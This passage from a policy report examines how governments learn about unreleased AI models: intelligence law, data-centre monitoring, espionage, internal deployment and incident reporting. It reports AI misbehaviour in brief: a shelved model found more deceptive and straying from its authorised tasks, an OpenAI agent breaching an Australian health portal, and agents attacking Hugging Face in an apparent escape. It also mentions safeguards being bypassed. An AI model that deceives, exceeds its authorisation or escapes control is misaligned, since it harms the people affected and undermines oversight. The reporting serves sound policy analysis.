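| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
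| Release | 7 April, to selected organisations | 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 26 June, to about 20 customers; 9 July, to the public |
| Who knew beforehand | Senior officials across the government; CISA and NIST by mid-April at the latest | Officials who had the launch date; government testers of the safeguards | Lutnick and other officials |
| How long before release | At least 9 days | Weeks, for the testers; exact dates unpublished | At least 2 days before the limited release and 15 before the public one |
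| What they did not know | At CISA, what the model would find in the systems it helps to protect | Amazon's way past the safeguards, and perhaps how little it added to other models | Probably the results of their own tests, until after the limited release |
| Main evidence | Company statements and press reports | Company statements, and unnamed sources on both sides | Company statements and press reports |

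### Whether companies will keep talking

A company that tells officials about a dangerous model risks losing control of its launch. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June directive that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. His argument is plausible. Anthropic warned officials about Mythos before most of them had heard of it, and three months later it became the first AI company to lose a product to export controls.

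Over the following weeks, however, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and accepted a delay that its chief executive disliked. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for their tests. The jailbreak promise addresses June's failure most directly, because officials would hear of a serious weakness from Anthropic as well as from its competitors and investors.

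Both companies made these concessions under pressure, and Anthropic's promise covers access before "broad release", not from the start of training or internal use. During those earlier stages, a company could tell officials less than it used to without breaking any of these promises, so Murphy's prediction could still come true.

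## What agencies can learn without a company's help

If an American company says nothing about a model it is training, US intelligence agencies have few lawful ways to find out about it. *Executive Order 12333* (1981, since amended) sets the main rules. It gives agencies wide freedom to collect information on foreigners but much less on a "United States person", a term that includes any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore US persons, but DeepSeek is not.

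### Collecting on American companies

An agency may collect information about a US person only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The procedures can cover anything public and anything the company agrees to share, for example through a briefing or a test. They can also cover foreign intelligence, which the order defines as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. The FBI normally collects foreign intelligence inside the United States. Other agencies may do so only when seeking significant foreign intelligence, and never to learn about a US person's domestic activities.

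Training a model in Ohio is a domestic activity. If the NSA wants to know whether Northlight, the invented company from earlier examples, has finished training Heron, it can read Northlight's publications or ask the company. It may not tap the company's network to find out. The order also bars the CIA from nearly all electronic surveillance inside the country, and only the FBI may search an American company's premises without consent. An agency can't secretly place an employee on Northlight's staff unless the agency's head finds this essential to a lawful purpose and follows approved procedures. The NSA also can't ask its British partner to tap the network, because the order forbids agencies to ask others to do what they may not do themselves.

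Agencies could still learn some things indirectly. If the NSA intercepted Chinese officials discussing Heron, the conversation would count as foreign intelligence, but the agency would learn only what those officials believed about the model.

The rules also slow down ordinary conversation. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on the national-security news site The Cipher Brief, says analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting experts in American industry, because their agencies treat such a call as intelligence collection. It argues for loosening the rules, since most new technology now comes from companies.

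Civil-liberties groups worry instead that agencies collect too much. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says on its page *Executive Order 12333* that the NSA used the order to justify intercepting data travelling between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. The page quotes Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, on the agencies' compliance: "If they deviated from their own rules, how would it be discovered?"

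The Cipher Brief's proposal would be fairly harmless if it only let analysts phone engineers who are willing to talk. Covert collection would be most useful to an agency when a company refuses to help, but the risk of abuse would also be greatest then.

Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether any US agency covertly tracks the models that American labs are training, but the law makes a routine programme of this kind unlikely.

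### Counterintelligence and the FBI

The government has a lawful interest in what happens inside a lab when foreign spies may be working there. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign espionage and sabotage. The FBI coordinates it inside the United States and the CIA abroad. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the June 2026 national security directive told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

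Suppose the FBI suspects that an engineer at Northlight is copying files for a foreign government. Its agents would ask who has access to Heron's parameters, how the company logs access and what the engineer has taken. They would learn that the model exists and a lot about how well Northlight protects it, which CAISI's tests mostly don't cover. But they would have no particular reason to find out whether Heron can break into a bank's computers.

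An agency cannot start such an inquiry with intrusive techniques just because a company has stayed silent. Before an agency uses a technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The order does not affect ordinary criminal investigations, so the FBI could also investigate a company that it suspected of a crime.

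### Estimating a training run from outside

Large training runs need a lot of chips, electricity and cooling, which companies cannot easily hide. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, it finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then studies the images together with building permits and company disclosures. The cooling equipment is especially useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a large site needs massive chillers, which are visible from above and indicate how much heat the chips produce.

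An analyst can go from power to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they reach 40 percent of that speed on average and run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

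This is about two and a half times the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations that Heron needs. The analyst has to assume two of the four inputs, the speed and the length of the run, and has only an estimate of the number of chips. Modest errors in all three add up:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
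| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is five times the low one. The analyst can still conclude that the site could train a frontier model.

The type of chip can matter more than any of these. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. By these estimates, a megawatt supports about 840 H100-equivalents now and will support about 2,300 in 2028. An analyst who measured the electrical power correctly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could be wrong by a factor of nearly three. Records of chip sales help correct this, if the analyst can get them.

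Outside observation gives an agency the earliest notice it can get without asking a company. The largest data centres take up to two years to build, so an official who follows permits and power contracts can tell where a very large training run could happen long before anyone has planned the model.

But the official cannot tell whether the run takes place. The same chips could be processing customers' queries, running hundreds of small experiments or sitting idle. Epoch AI counts 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, and says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The official may not even know who is using a site. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative". Even knowing that a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations had finished there would give only a rough idea of what the resulting model could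 do.

American agencies can use all of Epoch's work because it is public. They have less freedom with their own satellites, since the order's provision on overhead reconnaissance covers images that are "not directed at specific United States persons". An agency that photographed Northlight's data centre to watch Northlight would need another justification.

### How reliable such detection is

Most published work on detection comes from researchers studying whether countries could verify a treaty limiting AI development. They ask how well an inspector could find a data centre that its owner wanted to hide, which is harder than finding an American one with a building permit.

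Agencies start with an uncertain count of the world's data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim were only 70 percent confident in that range, and they thought it was probably an undercount because they lacked data on Chinese facilities and on some that companies run for themselves. They estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts.

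Whether agencies can detect a data centre depends largely on its size. Below 10 megawatts, *How to Catch a GPU* finds no power signature that distinguishes a data centre from a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a site just under that limit could hold about 7,700 H100s, so a developer could spread 100,000 chips over 13 such sites. Training would be slower, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances.

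Agencies can learn more by combining methods. Customs records can show where components went, and infrared images can show waste heat from a concealed building, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity, but to find out, an analyst usually needs the utility's cooperation or a spy inside the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that detailed power measurements may also help to distinguish developing a model from serving customers, which satellite images leave unclear. Someone would have to take those measurements at the site.

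*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) tests the idea on an extreme case. It concludes that a country could train a model under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Few factories make suitable pressure vessels and few ships lay power cables, so intelligence agencies could detect the project much more easily during construction than afterwards. China already has a small commercial underwater data centre off Hainan, about 30 yards down, but it is not secret. According to The Washington Times (2025), it appears in a 2025 report by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The report gives the addresses, capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centres.

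### What US agencies knew about DeepSeek

The legal limits on collection do not apply when the developer is Chinese, so US agencies could in principle know more about an unreleased model in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, is the best-documented test case.

The agencies have said very little about what they knew beforehand. The Cipher Brief notes that most of their work is classified, and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A week after R1 came out, the White House press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's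 AI* (2025). Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says" (Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025)). Warner has access to secret briefings that most members of Congress don't get, so his question suggests that he had received no firm assessment, though he could also have been keeping one to himself.

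Officials did have one forecast, from a company. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said in June 2025 that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company had told National Security Council and Energy Department officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The forecast was right about the timing, as DeepSeek caught up about five months later, but OpenAI had expected the first rival to be American. Mulligan called DeepSeek's catching up a "jarring moment" for the government as well, The Washington Times reported.

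Watching for large data centres would not have helped agencies spot DeepSeek. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, according to CSET. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 2.7 megawatts, a level at which a data centre is hard to tell from a hospital. But Chinese newspapers had been praising the company since 2023, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on it. An analyst who read this coverage would have known that DeepSeek was a serious laboratory, though not necessarily that R1 was coming.

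Even the size of DeepSeek's chip stock remained in dispute for months. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had at least 20,000 chips of the H100's generation, while the head of an American AI company claimed that it had 50,000 H100s. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that it had far fewer H100s than that, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

By June 2025 a senior US official was claiming, more specifically, that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia (The Japan Times (2025)). The official offered no public evidence. A year later the government reportedly came close to blacklisting DeepSeek on such grounds, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China (Collins (2026), *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing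 to China's military and intelligence*). The absence of sanctions is therefore poor evidence that officials lacked information.

The strongest public sign of advance knowledge dates from February 2026. A senior administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The official thought the chips were probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April.

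In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided independent evidence for part of this claim. Before training starts, a program fills the parameter file with random numbers that depend partly on the hardware, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. The investigators recovered the traces from published models and searched for the hardware settings that reproduced them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched the previous generation of chips. The investigators confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for one DeepSeek model and one Moonshot model.

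The match shows which chips created the initial numbers. It supports the claim that the same chips did the training but does not prove it, and it does not show where the chips were. The method needs the published parameters, so no one could have used it to give a warning in February. The official evidently had another source or guessed correctly.

In that case, officials knew that the model existed and what hardware it was trained on. The interview did not show whether they knew what the model could do. The US government's published findings on the capabilities of Chinese models date from after their release. For instance, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models four months after DeepSeek released one of them.

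### Chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also train a model on restricted chips without bringing them into China, by renting them in a third country and using them over the internet. In 2025 the official who described DeepSeek's shell companies also accused DeepSeek of seeking remote access to data centres in Southeast Asia.

Most of the methods that work on a company's own data centre fail when the company rents computing power instead. If a Chinese lab rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia, the customs records would list a Malaysian importer, the power contract would belong to a Malaysian operator, and a satellite image would show a building that may serve dozens of customers. Epoch AI's database includes two sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, but an analyst could not tell from an image of either one whose program was running inside.

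Signals intelligence could in theory help identify the user by looking for network traffic patterns typical of large training runs. But once the training data is in place, a remote user needs to send only code and commands, and the data doesn't have to travel over the network. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. The most direct evidence is the operator's customer list, but even that may show only the name of a shell company.

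### Foreign agencies and American models

Foreign intelligence services face none of the American legal limits when they target American labs. What they can learn depends on how they gain access.

The least intrusive method is distillation, in which a developer collects large numbers of answers from someone else's model and trains its own model to imitate them. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation campaigns (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). They accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Distillation normally requires a model that outsiders can use, so it reveals little about an unreleased one.

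US officials disagree with some outside analysts about how much Chinese labs depend on copying American models. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has a classified annex, finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The Cipher Brief concluded from DeepSeek that Chinese developers could innovate as well as imitate. The same company can do both, but an agency that attributes most Chinese progress to copying would expect a Chinese model to follow an American one, and would be slow to notice one that came first.

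To learn about an unreleased model, a foreign intelligence service needs a person inside the company or a way into its network. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they were hired. This is better evidence than a press interview because companies are legally liable for false statements in such filings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and partitioned its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff.

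Court records contain less information. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he had copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. They would help a company build a data centre for training models, but did not include a model itself.

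In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' parameters, according to TechSpot. The arrest does not establish that a foreign government was involved. If one was, it might have heard about release dates and training plans, which American officials learn mainly from company briefings.

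An intelligence service could learn much more from a stolen parameter file. With Heron's file, it could remove the safeguards and test the model on its own computers for as long as it liked, whereas a US government laboratory might get a few weeks of access over a network connection. The service could then know Heron's abilities better than the NSA did.

American agencies may not hear about a theft, either. The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of how its technology worked. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

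## Models that are used only inside the companies

Most of the ways officials learn about a model are designed for models that will eventually be released. CAISI's agreements refer to a model's public release, the US review reportedly encourages companies to submit near-final models, and the EU's Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. California's summaries of internal-use risk cover earlier stages, but companies don't have to name a model in them. National agencies may not hear about a model that a company keeps for its own staff unless the company chooses to tell them.

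### Three unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error.

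Any official who read the news in October knew that this model existed and was very good at mathematics. Officials could not learn from the manuscripts whether it could break into computer networks, who could copy its parameters, or what else OpenAI's staff were using it for. No public evidence shows that a government had tested it. But US officials had probably heard something about such models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reports private talks between the administration and the leading companies since the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

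Anthropic published its own mathematical results on 30 November. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of independent cryptographers, found that using it against the current US standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But the panel expects others to improve the attack soon.

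Some members of the panel received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It is less clear when the government received them. NIST, which sets the standards in question, said on 3 December, three days after publication, that it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards. That is a short time to assess new mathematics of this kind, so NIST may have had advance notice or relied on the panel's work. No agency has said that it tested the models themselves.

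OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because the company had planned to release it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

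Whether US officials had GPT-6.1 by then depends on dates that OpenAI has not published. If the company had planned to give the model to partners on 15 October, the government could have had it under the review framework from 15 September, 13 days before the press reported that OpenAI had shelved it. But if OpenAI was waiting to submit a near-final version, officials may have received nothing. The British institute was even less likely to have seen the model, because the White House was then asking OpenAI to let American testers go first.

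VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name. GPT-6.1 could be among them, but OpenAI gave its own test results as the reason for shelving it. The two Anthropic models that the government took offline in June and the delayed GPT-5.6 might be most of the "several". His article suggests that the NSA knows more than official texts reveal, but he relies on unnamed sources and gives no dates.

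The lack of public evidence is also only weak evidence that governments had not tested these three models. The British institute published results for a model called DERWENT without disclosing who made it, so governments sometimes test models that outsiders cannot identify.

A company that shelves a model no longer has its main reason to show it to officials, but its staff can still use the model. OpenAI could have kept GPT-6.1 for its own programmers, or trained it further into GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Apart from California's requirement for summaries, no American law in force would have required the company to tell a government which of these it did.

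### When officials learned about the weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are more serious than the lattice attack, but the statement says they are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

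Official texts, company statements and press reports together give this sequence:

- **Summer 2026:** the companies and the administration begin to talk privately about AI and encryption, according to VandeHei's unnamed sources.
- **October:** Anthropic finds a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting data online. This comes from unnamed sources in the New York Times, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026).
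- **November:** OpenAI largely reproduces the result, according to the same report.
- **2 December:** the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).
- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms that it knows of the discovery.
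- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI confirm their part.

The date the US government learned of the weakness is not public. The companies said they had "promptly reported" it but would not publish exact discovery timelines. If the Times has the months right, the government learned of the weakness no more than about two months after Anthropic discovered it. If "promptly" also means within days, the government knew in October or early November. The summer talks do not contradict this, since the companies could have described their general progress before they had a specific result.

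This is the best-documented case in which a government learned early about something an unreleased model had done. The companies and the agencies agree on the record that the disclosure came before any public announcement. There is no comparable record for Mythos. No law is known to have required the disclosure. The companies say they reported a discovery, but they don't say whether they let the NSA use the models that made it. The agency may therefore know about one dangerous result but have to rely on the companies' account of what else the models can do.

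The companies and the government also decided together what to tell everyone else. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. Outsiders could not tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers or something new until the NCSC said the next day that it was new. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid more of the mixed messages that had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. According to VandeHei, the private disclosures led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

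Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that his agency had heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He gave no date, and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, so the two agencies do share some information about what unreleased American models have done. It is still unknown whether they also share test results, or whether UK AISI was told about the discovery.

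Telling the government may have harmed the companies. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. On 6 December Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two days later the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, and an office other than the NSA could have made it.

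### Incidents that governments heard about late

Companies were slower to report some incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the technology magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules for AI.

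Part of a delay like this may come before the company itself knows about the breach. If OpenAI noticed it only in late August, it told Australia within weeks, but if it noticed in June, it waited more than two months. This matters for any future rule because a reporting deadline usually runs from when the company discovers an incident, and a company that does not check what its agents have done may discover very few. Data-breach laws don't help much either, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach. In this case that organisation was on the Australian side and first had to notice the intrusion.

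The public heard much sooner about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the company disclosed it that month. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, according to the complaint in which Protect Democracy sued for the US review framework. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own analysis that day at OpenAI's invitation. They used about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and found that roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

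The complaint does not include the date federal officials were told. The attack and its disclosure both happened in July, so officials heard at most about a month late, and possibly before the public did. The official reaction was muted at first, and even California, which later opened an investigation, did not require a report.

Protect Democracy praises the published analyses and contrasts them with the secrecy of the federal review. It argues that outside researchers cannot find out whether the government tests for this kind of escape, so they can't tell whether their work fills a gap or duplicates government testing. The group had an interest in making this point, since it was asking a court to speed up the release of the framework, but the point is sound. The government may also lack information that outside researchers have. Two private organisations received detailed records of how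 an unreleased model had behaved, and no public evidence shows that any federal agency received the same.

### The argument for reporting internal use

Well before these incidents, researchers were worried about how little governments knew. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that AI was moving too fast for ordinary policymaking, and that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Much of what they proposed to measure, such as progress on published benchmarks, was available to anyone with the staff to collect it, so governments were uninformed at the time mostly because they had not tried to find out.

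By 2024, more of the important information was inside companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and independent experts, and adjust the content to the recipient. For example, a government might receive a dangerous test result in full, while a competitor might receive only a warning to check its own models for the same ability. Officials could then base rules on actual risks rather than guesses.

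In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that testing a model in the last weeks before release is too late to address risks that begin earlier. A thief can steal a model as soon as its parameters exist, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can do harm if the company gives it access to important systems. The Hugging Face attack later supported part of this argument, since at least one of the models involved was still unreleased.

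*AI Behind Closed Doors*, the 2025 report by Stix and colleagues, added a concern about speed. A company could use its best model to do research on the next one, then use that model to work on the one after it. Suppose Northlight never releases Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, but uses it from July to help build a successor, which it offers to the government for testing the following March. Officials would then see a model two steps ahead of anything they had tested before, and would have had no chance to notice how quickly Northlight was moving. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain great power this way without anyone outside realising, or could lose control of a model that was helping to build its own replacement.

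The strength of this argument depends on how much a model speeds up research. The October manuscripts show that an internal model can do a great deal of original work in a field where answers can be checked. AI research is messier, and a large training run may still take weeks even if the model can prove theorems quickly. Officials would need information from inside the companies to settle the question, which is an argument for some reporting.

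*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, 2026) examines whether existing American and European rules would supply that information. It finds that the rules are unclear about whether internal models count, that assessments capture a single moment while the model keeps changing, and that regulators depend on the company to tell them what to look at. For instance, a quarterly summary could accurately describe a model that staff had replaced by the time anyone read it. Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a better report would contain, proposing short public summaries with details going to regulators in confidence.

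### Objections to reporting

In the encryption case, even a leak without the details would help a rival state. Once its researchers learned that a widely used method had a mathematical weakness, they would know where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods, and Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms.

However, a finding that a company does not report to the government can still leak from the company itself. VandeHei points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. An agency that knows about a finding can help to protect it and can begin replacing the affected systems in its own networks. The classified channel between the NSA and the NCSC also shows that governments can share a sensitive discovery without publishing it. The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit who reads a report than to have no report at all.

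The burden of reporting falls mainly on governments, and a rough calculation suggests that testing the models would take far more staff than reading the reports. If five companies each reported every quarter on ten versions of their internal models, there would be 200 reports a year. If an expert needed two days to read each one, the work would take 400 days, or about two full-time employees. If five testers spent two weeks checking each version, they would need 10,000 working days, or about 45 employees, which is more than CAISI's whole budget could pay for.

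An agency the size of CAISI could therefore read the reports but verify only a small share of them. Those checks would still be worthwhile if companies did not know in advance which reports would be checked. Testing one version in ten would take four or five people. A greater danger is that the reports would go to an office without the experts to understand them. That office would have a legal record of having been warned but would not know how to respond.

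A reporting rule could make companies less willing to look for dangerous abilities. If the administration did ask the companies to stop their work on encryption after they reported their progress, other companies have a reason to delay reporting similar findings or to avoid running the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI defended such research in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A rule could reduce the problem by requiring companies to run particular tests and report the results, but it would do little about abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

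### What insiders can tell officials

If a company says nothing, its employees may be the only people who can tell a government about an unreleased model. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why few do. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. Confidentiality agreements also kept staff from raising concerns about their company with anyone outside it.

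A month later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for providing it. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures. The complaint is a clear case of staff going to officials, but it concerned contracts that hindered reporting rather than a particular model.

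In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Government testers who reach a model over a network connection cannot discover such weaknesses, and a company is unlikely to volunteer them in a briefing. But Saunders had already left OpenAI and was describing weaknesses from his time there, so senators learned of them too late to act during that period.

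The law has since improved, but unevenly. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. An engineer who only uses an unreleased model and sees something alarming must rely on the state's general protection for reporting violations of the law, which may not apply if the company hasn't broken any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group nationwide, including contractors, when they report security flaws or dangers to federal officials.

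No current employee is publicly known to have warned a national agency about a particular unreleased model. Some may have done so confidentially, and California's attorney general does not have to publish anonymised figures on the reports his office receives until 2027. Even good legal protection for employees who report would not help with a model that few employees know about. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings on encryption and tightened security around their most capable models. These measures make the findings and models harder to steal, but they also leave fewer people who could tell an official if the company stopped reporting.

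## Language models and weapons-relevant AI in agencies' priorities

How much an agency learns about unreleased models also depends on how hard it tries. American defence and intelligence agencies have worked on AI for decades, but until recently they concentrated on weapons-relevant AI, meaning AI for military systems such as targeting software and autonomous vehicles. They paid much less attention to the general-purpose language models that companies were training. These priorities were reasonable for some years but became harder to defend as language models improved.

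### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI was talking to US officials before it had a notable language model. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build AI as capable as a human, according to a New Yorker account relayed in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). The agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch" for government money. The account is third-hand and became public almost nine years later. If it is accurate, some officials had an early reason to discount what AI companies told them.

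OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest version because of concerns about misuse. By August it had shared that version with four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, according to OpenAI. None of them was a national agency. The company had discussed synthetic text in testimony to Congress in June.

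Officials could have learned about GPT-2's capabilities without OpenAI's help, because a government laboratory with a modest budget could have replicated the model. It had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and more than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated it.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected users the next month. There is no public sign that any agency heard about it earlier. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, then worked with GPT-3 for six months and reported in 2021 on how well it could write disinformation. One of them, Ben Buchanan, later became the Biden White House's adviser on AI, so at least one senior official had used a frontier model before most of the public could.

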